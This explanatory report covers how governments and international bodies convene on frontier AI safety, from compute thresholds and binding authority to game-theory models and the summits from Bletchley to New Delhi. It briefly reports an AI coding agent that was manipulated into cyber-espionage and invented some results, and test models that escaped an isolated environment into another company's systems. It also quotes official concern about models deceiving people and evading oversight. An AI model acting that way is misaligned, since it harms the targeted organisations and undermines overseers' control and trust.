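# How governments and international bodies convene on frontier AI safety, and what it achieves

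## What is frontier AI, and who has authority over it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering chemistry questions, whereas most earlier AI programs did only one. Examples include Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, make such models, but people almost everywhere use them or are affected by them. Governments, the European Commission and the United Nations try to reduce the dangers partly by convening, which means bringing states, companies and scientists together to talk, agree on a text or make pledges. These meetings cannot compel anyone to act.

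### How to tell a frontier model

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) gave an early definition of frontier AI as foundation models (large models that others adapt to their own uses) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Because nobody can reliably predict which new models will be dangerous, the paper proposed that duties begin before anyone had found a danger.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which companies adopted, defines frontier AI more simply, as highly capable general-purpose AI that can "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This definition depends on how capable a model is relative to others, not on how dangerous it is. Oddly, a model stops counting as frontier AI as soon as better ones overtake it, although it can do just as much harm as before.

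Several legislatures have settled on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, because they want something they can measure. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) cites two such thresholds. A Californian statute places the frontier above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, while the EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10<sup>25</sup>, a tenth as much. The choice of threshold has diplomatic consequences. On outside estimates of their training compute, France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both fall below the Californian threshold, so by that measure neither country hosts a frontier developer.

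Compute is also becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent gains have come increasingly from refining models after their initial training and giving them more computing power while they work. The newest definition, in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), has no compute threshold. It also includes robots and agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help), on the ground that tools and permissions change what the same model can do. The Beijing-based conference leaves military uses aside.

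### The risks on the diplomatic agenda

Researchers' lists of AI risks tend to be longer than governments'. The World Internet Conference uses five headings, which range from crime and false information to catastrophe and include failures in hospitals or power grids and slow effects on jobs and schooling. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), states, AI developers and civil society groups agreed in the Paris Call for AI Security of 9 November 2026 that tests should pay particular attention to cyberattacks, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical misuse, and to loss of control.

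**Misuse** has the most evidence behind it, especially in cyber security. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had tricked its coding agent into trying to spy on roughly thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports that the operators persuaded the model it was doing defensive testing, and that it then did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the model invented some results, so people had to check its work.

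Capability has grown quickly since then. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that no public model could finish its simulated attack on a company, although the best ones got more than halfway, at about £65 an attempt. In July British and American government testers ran a 32-step simulated intrusion that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest closed models completed it six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off those models' safeguards to find the upper limit, so an ordinary customer would not get the same performance. The March and July exercises may not match step for step, but the trend is clear.

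The evidence is thinner for biological and chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. Being unable to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than demonstrating it. An attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, and it remains difficult to judge how much protection those barriers still give.

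**Loss of control** is more disputed. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this, but their evidence stops at December 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski object to press accounts of models "gone rogue" and instead blame people for disabling safeguards and not enforcing any boundary. If they are right, part of the danger arises inside developers' test facilities before public release, where foreign governments can see least.

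**Concentration of power** differs from other problems because it can arise even if every model works as intended. The worry is that a few companies, or the states that host them, will control AI that everyone else depends on. This matters most to governments that buy their AI from abroad. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, named the problem in his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though the report has no chapter on it.

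### Why the risks cross borders

Few countries have a frontier developer because building a leading system takes so much money and computing power. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge systems grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. They also cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which the United States and China together hold about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier systems.

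The effects of frontier AI spread much more widely than the machinery behind it. A model acquires its capabilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them, wherever the customer is. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. A developer's choices about training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce it, but offenders may generate it in any country the model reaches. In the espionage case, a group linked to China used an American company's model against targets that had no say over the model or the group.

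Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, so that anyone with enough computing power can run it. This greatly benefits researchers and poorer countries, but a developer cannot recall weights after release, and users can remove the safeguards more easily. In the July test, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the simulated intrusion once in ten attempts. It performed well below the closed American models, but no government can now withdraw it.

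The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) concluded from facts like these that rules made by single countries or regions struggle to constrain AI, and argued for a system centred on the United Nations. The signatories of the Paris Call also held that neither states nor companies can manage the risks alone, the Turkish broadcaster NTV reported in *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). It seems right to say that national rules struggle rather than fail, since some countries can do a great deal on their own.

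### Who can bind whom

Most bodies that discuss frontier AI cannot legally bind anyone, meaning they cannot impose duties that a court or public authority can enforce.

The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the EU also takes part. The G20 is larger and includes China, India, Brazil and the African Union. Neither has a founding treaty or a permanent staff. The country that chairs each group has a large say in what it discusses. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants AI near the top of the agenda when his country chairs the G20 in 2027. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a formal international organisation with a treaty, a Paris headquarters and 38 member countries, most of them wealthy. It collects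 data and drafts common standards.

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. By 2024, the United Kingdom, the United States, South Korea, Canada, Japan, Singapore and France had set them up, according to Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, which stressed that they were not regulators. The British institute has since become the AI Security Institute, and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

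| Actor | Whom it can bind on frontier AI | How its power works |
|---|---|---|
| National parliament or regulator | Companies and people within its jurisdiction | Makes or enforces law, with fines, licences or bans; its grip is firmest on a company based there. |
| European Commission | Developers that offer models in the EU | Enforces the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models and can fine those who breach them. |
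| UN General Assembly | No state or company | Debates, recommends, and creates UN bodies such as expert panels. |
| UN Security Council | All UN member states | Can order states to act on a threat to peace, unless a permanent member vetoes. |
| UN Secretary-General | Nobody | Can call meetings, appoint advisers and bring a threat to the Security Council's attention. |
| G7 and G20 | Nobody | Leaders agree joint statements, and each government decides what to do at home. |
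| OECD | Nobody, through its AI principles | Its AI principles are a recommendation; a treaty negotiated there would bind the states that joined it. |
| AI safety institute | Nobody, as a rule | Tests models, usually by agreement with the developer, and advises its government. |
| AI company | Itself, and its users by contract | Decides within the law whether to train, release, restrict or withdraw a model, until it publishes the weights. |

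All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly, but under Article 10 of the United Nations Charter it can only "make recommendations". The 15-member Security Council can issue orders if at least nine members vote for them and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against them. Both countries that host the leading developers therefore hold a veto. Even if a resolution passed, it would normally place duties on governments, which would then have to impose them on companies through national law.

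Agreements that states negotiate within the OECD are legally binding on the parties, according to the organization's guide to its legal instruments, but OECD members have not chosen that form for their AI principles.

### The gap

One well-placed government can restrict access to frontier AI worldwide, as the United States did in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could receive the company's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Foreign customers got the more widely used model back on 1 July, with tighter guardrails. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

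Woodward and Rogoyski, who recount the episode, divide the world into "producer states" (the United States and China) and "dependent states" (everyone else, to varying degrees). China also has export controls and could restrict its companies' future models. The letter was a crude tool, however. It decided who could use two models, but controlling access does not make a developer test a model properly. It also could not have restricted a Chinese model or one whose weights were already public.

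A dependent state has much less authority over frontier AI. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and the EU. Each must govern models made by companies "it cannot license or tax". Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Almost no testing body had the power to act on its findings. Prohibitions covered how people use a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so enforcement has to wait until someone has caused harm.

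Any state can set conditions for entry to its own market, so "cannot license or tax" is a little too strong. Schwab and colleagues review both sides of the dispute over how much leverage this gives. On one side, a developer may be able to sell the same model everywhere and just write fuller documents for the strict market, which costs little once the model exists. On the other, some safety measures change the model itself, and separate versions for each country would be expensive, so a strict market could set the standard for all. The second argument is strongest for a market as large as the EU's. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties in the sample, but a developer that disliked them could presumably leave at little cost. Governments in that position can still regulate how people use AI within their borders. To influence anything that happens before release, they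 mostly have to persuade the developers or the two states that can command them.

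## How does convening differ from regulation, and how can it change behaviour?

A government that cannot order a developer to test its models can still invite the developer to a meeting. For most such meetings, the host picks the guests, fixes the agenda, drafts a text, sets a date, collects pledges and then tries to track them. The host has a lot of control at the start of this process but very little by the end.

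### What the host controls

Hosts of the AI summits have usually decided alone whom to invite, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Britain invited ministers from 27 countries and the EU to the first day at Bletchley, but only some of those governments joined the leaders' session the next day. Inviting more countries is fairer but makes the meeting harder to manage, while a short list makes agreement easier but lets everyone else dismiss the result as the work of a rich countries' club. The host also cannot make governments take the meeting seriously, and some send a president while others send a junior official.

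Agenda-setting means deciding which problems people discuss, in what terms and in what order. It gives a summit's host influence even when nobody votes, because participants make no pledges about a danger they don't discuss. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) includes agenda-setting among the jobs that governments hand to third parties, citing the European Commission's right to propose EU laws. A summit host also makes proposals, but only the Commission's go to bodies that can turn them into law.

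A host can misuse the agenda by favouring its own industry, or spoil it by adding too many topics. In *The AI Summit Series*, a post for the research non-profit GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), Velasco describes how the topics multiplied. Bletchley dealt only with the safety of advanced AI, and Seoul added innovation and inclusivity. Paris planned five workstreams, and safety was only part of one. Senior people cannot engage deeply with that many subjects in a day or two, so they either skim them all or neglect some.

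Next, delegations that would each have written something different need a single draft to argue over. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* describes bargaining as a situation in which the parties prefer different agreements but share an interest in avoiding damaging disagreement. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained how people in that position settle on one option. They look for a **focal point**, an option that stands out so clearly that each person expects the others to choose it and to expect the same of everyone else.

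Schelling tested this on acquaintances with questionnaires. In one game, two players had to write down the same letter, out of five, to win anything. One player proposed the letter R before the organiser banned further talk. Eight of the nine respondents in the other player's position wrote R, although a match on R paid them $2 and a match on another letter would have paid them $5. In a different game, the owner and the finder of $16 had to submit claims totalling no more than $16. A mediator with no power over either suggested $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, then left. All 15 respondents followed his suggestion.

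These experiments used tiny samples and artificial games, and the players could not talk to each other, whereas diplomats negotiate by talking. Still, the results show how a host without authority can influence which agreement the parties reach, provided they all want one. They also suggest how a draft can fail. Schelling asked people to divide a $25 tax bill between two taxpayers, and most split it in proportion to income when incomes were the only facts he gave them. When he added family size, spending habits and other details, most chose an equal split, because the extra facts made income stand out less. In the same way, a declaration on too many subjects may make any one of them stand out less. Delegations can also refuse to sign, and the usual way to persuade them is to make the wording vaguer.

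A summit sets a deadline, because ministers and chief executives do not like to arrive with nothing to announce. Velasco and colleagues call the summits a "forcing function" for this reason. At Seoul, companies promised to present their risk management frameworks in Paris. But the host cannot control what participants announce, and they can repackage an old plan as news. Summits can also come too often. The early ones were supposed to take place about every six months, which leaves little time to carry out one set of promises before making the next. The pressure also depends on there being another summit, and when Velasco wrote her GovAI post, shortly before Paris, nobody had announced any plans for the series after it.

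A host collecting pledges can suggest the wording and publish the names of those who signed, which also exposes those who did not, but it cannot choose how much the signatories promise. Since signing is voluntary, parties will tend to promise what they already do or were about to do, so a long list of signatures may only mean that the pledge required little. Velasco also worries that declarations on different topics will pile up from one summit to the next until people lose track of them.

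The host is weakest at follow-up. It has no inspectors, and the next host has its own priorities. Journalists and researchers can compare promises with conduct, but they mostly have to rely on what the companies choose to publish.

### Regulation and company policy

The law backs each step of regulation. A legislature gives an authority a mandate, and one or the other writes a rule. Inspectors can demand documents or access. A breach leads to a penalty, which the company can challenge in court. None of these steps requires the company's consent. In self-governance, by contrast, a company's managers write the rule, check whether staff have followed it and decide what happens if they have not.

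| | Convening | Regulation | Company self-governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the duty comes from | A party's own promise | Law | The company's own policy |
| Whom it covers | Those who sign | Everyone in the jurisdiction who meets the legal definition | One company |
| Who checks | Whoever the parties let in, and often nobody | An authority that can demand evidence | The company's staff, or outsiders they choose |
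| What a breach costs | Embarrassment and lost trust | Fines, orders or a ban | Whatever customers, investors and critics impose |
| What happens if the rule is wrong | Parties renegotiate or walk away | The company appeals, or the legislature changes the law | Managers rewrite the policy |

The right to appeal is part of what makes coercion acceptable, because regulators make mistakes and a court can stop them. A country that is not invited to a summit cannot appeal its exclusion. The big advantage of self-governance by AI companies is that the people in charge see the test results first and can stop a release the same day, but they can also weaken the safety policy just as quickly.

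Convening, self-governance and regulation overlap in practice. At the Seoul summit, companies promised to write safety frameworks, so the meeting led to self-governance. According to Velasco and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with a law, then built on the summit commitments.

### Why states sign what nobody can enforce

Lawyers call a binding treaty hard law. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) defines soft law as non-binding promises that create expectations about future conduct, and non-binding interpretations of binding rules. Guzman and Meyer treat it as a spectrum that runs from treaties down to mere politics. Other scholars also consider how precise a text is and whether states have let a third party interpret and apply it, so a treaty with vague duties and no court can be fairly soft.

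States use soft law surprisingly often. They spend months negotiating important agreements and then declare them unenforceable, which two large companies would rarely do with a final deal. Guzman and Meyer explain this partly by arguing that breaking an international agreement destroys value. In a commercial dispute, the party at fault pays damages to the victim. A state that breaks a treaty loses some of its reputation, which doesn't help its partner, and may face retaliation, which also harms the partner. A more binding agreement therefore deters more breaches but makes each one more harmful to everyone involved.

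They also argue that states choose soft law when they are unsure whether a rule will still suit them later, since soft law is easier to abandon or revise. This fits frontier AI well, as the problems with compute thresholds show. Governments may even accept more demanding promises if they are non-binding.

States do sometimes keep such promises. President Carter signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear arms with the Soviet Union in 1979, but the United States never ratified it, and in 1982 the Reagan administration said it would not seek ratification. Both sides still kept to the terms for several years, each on condition that the other did. Each could count the other's missile silos from space, but nobody can yet check as easily what happens inside a data centre.

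Guzman and Meyer call focal points the least significant of the reasons they give for using soft law. A focal point is enough only where the parties gain nothing by breaking their agreement.

A host can also work through others. *Orchestration*, a 2015 book chapter, classifies governance by whether the governor deals with its targets directly and whether it has hard control. A ministry that gives orders is governing directly with hard control, and one that hires an agent it can dismiss is governing indirectly with hard control. Ministers who ask developers for pledges are governing directly but softly. **Orchestration** is indirect and soft. The governor uses money, guidance or public approval to enlist willing intermediaries, who influence the targets. A summit host does this when it encourages AI safety institutes to agree on common tests, which the institutes then ask developers to accept.

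The World Health Organization is a successful example. Some member states wanted to remain the only source of reports on disease outbreaks within their borders. The organisation built new networks that spread this information over the internet, and by the time governments noticed, the networks had already proved useful against the SARS epidemic. The governments then approved them.

Abbott and colleagues acknowledge that orchestration can fail. The most willing intermediaries may be incapable, and capable ones may lose interest. When the United Nations is the orchestrator, the result can be "bluewashing", in which intermediaries use its name as cover for activity that achieves nothing. Orchestration works especially badly when the orchestrator asks intermediaries to risk heavy losses. The mercenary captains of Renaissance Italy were reluctant to fight battles in which they might lose their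 livelihood or their lives, and the unpaid local notables who collected taxes in early modern states were bad at taxing themselves. AI companies will probably behave similarly, sharing safety research much more readily than they delay a profitable model.

Abbott and colleagues reply that where nobody can give orders, orchestration should be compared with no governance. That standard is fair for Kenya or the UN Secretary-General, but too generous to the United States, China or the EU, which could legislate and may find it more comfortable to hold a summit instead.

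### Two states that can test or race

A small model shows when talk can change behaviour. Two states each choose either to test their frontier models properly before release or to race ahead without doing so. The numbers are the value each state places on the outcome.

| | B tests | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

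The best outcome for both states is that both test, but each risks testing alone and getting nothing. Suppose A thinks B will test with probability *p*. Testing is then worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Testing is better if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above 2/3.

If A puts the chance that the other state will test at 60 per cent, testing is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so A races. At 80 per cent, testing is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so A tests. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A meeting that raised both states' confidence from 60 to 80 per cent would move them from the worse outcome, where both race, to the better one, where both test, without paying or threatening either.

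A promise to test may not convince the other state, though. Even a state that plans to race gets 3 if the other tests and only 2 if the other does not, so it has reason to make the same promise, and a sensible opponent will allow for that. To be convincing, a state has to do something that a racer would not want to do, such as letting outside testers in.

Now suppose that racing alone pays 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner expects to dominate the market. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from testing, whatever A believes. Even if A is certain that B will test, it gets 5 by racing and 4 by testing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. More trust doesn't change either state's choice, so both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had tested.

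A penalty for racing can change that. If the penalty is between 1 and 2, racing alone gives a state less than the 4 it gets when both test, so a state that expects the other to test will test too. But racing when the other races still gives more than the 0 from testing alone, so a state that expects the other to race will race. This is an assurance game again, so each state's choice depends on its beliefs about the other. With a penalty of 1.5, each state tests if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to test. If the penalty is above 2, testing is better whatever the other state does, so neither needs to trust the other.

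A penalty too weak to change behaviour on its own can therefore still make a meeting useful. In such cases hard and soft law are "complements", one of three relationships listed in the subtitle of *Hard Vs. Soft Law* by Shaffer and Pollack (2010), alongside "alternatives" and "antagonists".

No authority above states can reliably fine them for breaking an agreement. States can instead make violations more damaging to the violator by making the agreement a formal treaty, requiring parties to submit to dispute resolution, and setting up monitoring (Guzman 2003). Retaliation also hurts the state that carries it out, so in a large group each member hopes that another will do the punishing. Penalties might also backfire. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, cite some evidence from contracts between individuals that coercion can make people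 less willing to keep a bargain voluntarily.

The model leaves out a great deal. It treats each state as a single player, although companies build the AI systems and may be racing a rival in the same city. There are more than two states, some are further ahead than others, and none knows exactly what the others want. Testing can be more or less thorough, and it can miss a danger. The table also omits payoffs for people in other countries, who may suffer most if something goes wrong.

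It also covers only one round. If the states face the same choice repeatedly, testing can survive even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state tests until the other races, then races forever. A state that breaks ranks gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round, so it does better to keep testing if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. Regular meetings could help by giving each side a chance to notice a breach and respond. But this only works if later rounds matter, and they matter little to a state that expects one sprint to give it a permanent lead.

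### Should the summits have a fixed format?

Velasco and colleagues published their memo on 3 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. They wanted to keep the deadlines and high-level attention of the early meetings while making the series less dependent on each host. Their main proposal was to split the summits into two tracks. Track 1 would bring together a core group of leading AI countries and the major companies to deal with the governance of advanced AI. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would cover how AI can serve the public.

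The Track 1 countries would choose each host from among themselves two years ahead, voting on competing bids and rotating between regions. The previous, current and next hosts would work together as a "troika" under a multi-year agenda. A small permanent staff would keep the records. There would be one summit a year, with a technical meeting in between.

In her GovAI post, Velasco has the narrower aim of finding a niche for the series. Leaders already have the G7, the G20, Davos and several UN events to attend, and she argues that they will stop coming to the AI summits unless these offer something different. She wants the series to focus mainly on advanced AI, give companies and civil society a serious role, and tie its agenda to the work of the AI safety institutes. She grants that a broad agenda brings attention to neglected issues and the links between them, but thinks the loss of focus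 outweighs these benefits.

Both proposals rest on the claim that the first two summits succeeded because of their format. Their authors were well placed to judge this, but hardly neutral. Henry de Zoete, one of the memo's main authors, led Britain's work on Bletchley and was its co-lead negotiator for Seoul. Velasco also somewhat overstates the gap the summits filled. She writes that companies' safety commitments "simply could not have occurred" in a state-focused venue such as the G7, but the G7 had issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023.

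The membership of Track 1 is a bigger problem. The memo's provisional list has 15 countries and the EU, with none in Africa or Latin America. Since only Track 1 members could host, hosting would never rotate to either region. Kenya is not on the list even though it belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes. Governments like Kenya's could discuss the benefits of AI but would have no part in the core group's decisions about its dangers. The memo concedes that a select group would lose some legitimacy, and argues that larger forums seldom reach concrete results. That may be true, but an excluded government has little reason to respect what the core group decides.

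The two proposals are also in tension over China. Velasco wants the agenda to stay close to the safety institutes, but the memo, of which she is the lead author, warns that relying heavily on their network could make China feel shut out, since it was not a member. Losing China would seriously weaken a series about the most capable models, because it is one of the two countries that make most of them.

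Companies pose a similar difficulty. Velasco would give each category of stakeholder equal representation on planning committees, although governments would keep the final say. This would bring in people who know how the models work, but it would also let developers help decide which of their own risks are discussed. Two of the memo's authors worked for one of those developers, Google DeepMind.

Finally, a fixed format might remove the series' main attraction for leaders. Presidents and prime ministers put effort into a summit partly because they can shape it around their own priorities, as Velasco and colleagues acknowledge. They propose a compromise in which a Track 1 committee would set the core agenda and each host would keep final authority over what its summit produced. If the two disagreed, the host would presumably win, because it would be paying for and chairing the event. A small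 permanent staff that recorded every pledge and published what became of it would take much less control away from the host and would strengthen the weakest step in the process.

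## What did the AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi produce?

Governments held four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026. Each produced a legally non-binding text for countries to endorse. About three times as many countries endorsed the fourth text as the first, but the passages on severe risk, the original reason for the summits, shrank to very little.

| Summit text | Who endorsed it | United States | China |
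|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 89 countries and two international organisations, by 24 February | Yes | Yes |

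### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak's government held the first summit at Bletchley Park. The government wanted to "identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The United States and China both attended and endorsed the result.

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), the signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and admitted that nobody fully understood what the models could do. They said developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

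The promises were much weaker than the warning. Governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write their own policies, which might differ "based on national circumstances". On frontier AI risks in particular, they resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The words "as appropriate" let each government decide whether to act.

A smaller group went further on the second day. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that the leaders of ten countries and the EU met the heads of the main Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They agreed that governments and developers should work together on testing. China had endorsed the warning about catastrophic harm but did not take part in this session or the testing plan.

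The Bletchley summit led to a scientific report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute around the summit, and the institute has survived a change of government. It is debatable how much credit the summit deserves for the institute, since Britain already had a taskforce doing similar work and could have made it permanent on its own.

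A British minister told the UK Parliament that the government had also used the run-up to the summit to encourage leading developers to publish their safety policies. Some of the summit's effect therefore came before it began, as one would expect if the deadline prompted developers to act. Finally, the participants agreed to keep meeting, which made Bletchley the first in a series, and the UK Government (2023) announced the next hosts on the first day.

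### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, with Britain as co-chair. The summit treated innovation and inclusivity as equal to safety, and the leaders' declaration calls the three "interrelated goals". The leaders represented the same ten countries and the EU that had joined the testing session at Bletchley. A wider group of ministers signed a longer statement the next day. Mexico and New Zealand were new to the list since Bletchley, and Brazil, China and Ireland were no longer on it.

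The ministers' statement has the most specific language on severe risk of any summit text. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces it. The ministers described two ways a model could pose a severe risk. It might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards, or copying and changing itself without permission.

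They also planned to identify thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which the risk would be severe unless the developer reduced it. This was the closest the summits have come to a rule that someone could check, unlike a general principle such as "AI should be safe". If governments had agreed, for example, that no developer should release a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen unless it had safeguards of a stated strength, testers could find out whether a given model crossed that threshold, and anyone could see whether the developer had kept to the agreement.

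The ministers wanted proposals ready before the next summit, in France. In a press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK Government announced that 27 nations "commit to work together on severe AI risks". The ministers' own statement was more cautious, saying that they "plan to collaborate" on thresholds "with the ambition of developing proposals", so a government that produced none would not strictly have broken the commitment.

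Leaders also said they intended to link the national AI safety institutes in a network, which began work later that year. Separately, 16 companies adopted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. The UK Government pointed out that the companies came from China as well as the United States, Europe and the Middle East. The Chinese government, however, did not sign the ministers' statement.

### Paris, February 2025

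France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, whereas Britain had called its own the AI Safety Summit. France co-chaired the summit with India, according to the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), and welcomed participants from more than 100 countries on 10 and 11 February 2025. President Macron opened his *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) by greeting entrepreneurs and investors alongside ministers and heads of state. France also used the summit to present plans for €109 billion of investment in AI.

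The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the summit statement with its list of signatories. The statement's six priorities cover access to AI, trustworthiness, innovation, jobs, the environment and international governance. Safety appears in the priorities as one of seven adjectives, in the aim of making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy".

A later paragraph on trust and safety is mostly about past work. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". They promised only to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", which roughly means false and manipulated content, and to continue work on transparency. They did not mention catastrophe, biological weapons or loss of control. The proposals on thresholds were due by this summit, but the statement contains neither proposals nor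 a new date for them.

The Paris summit did produce results on other subjects. Founding members launched a platform to fund and support AI in the public interest. The International Energy Agency took on an observatory to track how much energy AI uses. France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union started a coalition on the environmental effects of AI, which had 91 partners, 37 of them technology companies, according to the French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). Participants also reaffirmed that they would set up a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel on AI. Both now exist, but the summit was supporting a plan that UN members had already agreed to in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024.

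Published counts of the signatories range from 58 to 64. The Canadian government's site lists 58 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) also gave 58 countries for the signing on 11 February, which is the best official figure for the day the summit closed. On 12 February the Algerian broadcaster AL24 News, in *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025), attributed a figure of 61 to the Élysée, and the trade magazine HRD counted 64 signatories of all kinds in *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The higher numbers probably include late signatures, since the Élysée had said that more countries might still join, as Business Recorder reported in *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025).

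### Why the United States and Britain refused

Neither government immediately gave its reasons. The closest the US came to an explanation was Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit, three weeks after the Trump administration took office. He warned that "excessive regulation" could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, The Brussels Times reported. He also said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

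Britain cited the "national interest", according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. A government spokesperson quoted by HRD said Britain agreed with much of the text, but felt that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal properly with the harder questions about national security.

The American and British complaints about the Paris statement were nearly opposite: Washington worried about too much control of AI, while London thought the text was too vague about how to control it. The statement contains no call for government regulation, so the American complaint fits it poorly. Vance was probably criticizing the EU's AI Act, and the new administration may simply have disliked a text about inclusion, sustainability and the United Nations.

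The British complaint fits the evidence better. The statement contains little about security, and within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. But Britain also had an obvious interest in good relations with a new American president, and it had signed many vague declarations before. Its public explanation is consistent with either motive.

### New Delhi, February 2026

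India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first in the series held outside the richer countries. The five-day summit in New Delhi drew heads of state and the chief executives of the largest technology companies, according to Nolan (2026) in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. India wanted the discussion to be about who benefits from AI. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published on the site of the Embassy of India in Belgrade, opens with a Sanskrit motto meaning welfare and happiness for all. The participants wrote that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity".

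Most of the drafting happened before the leaders arrived. A revised draft that the Council of the EU circulated as *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) already had the final version's motto and opening sentences, with a blank for the number of participating countries. The final version omits the number, which suited the host because it wanted to keep collecting signatures after the summit.

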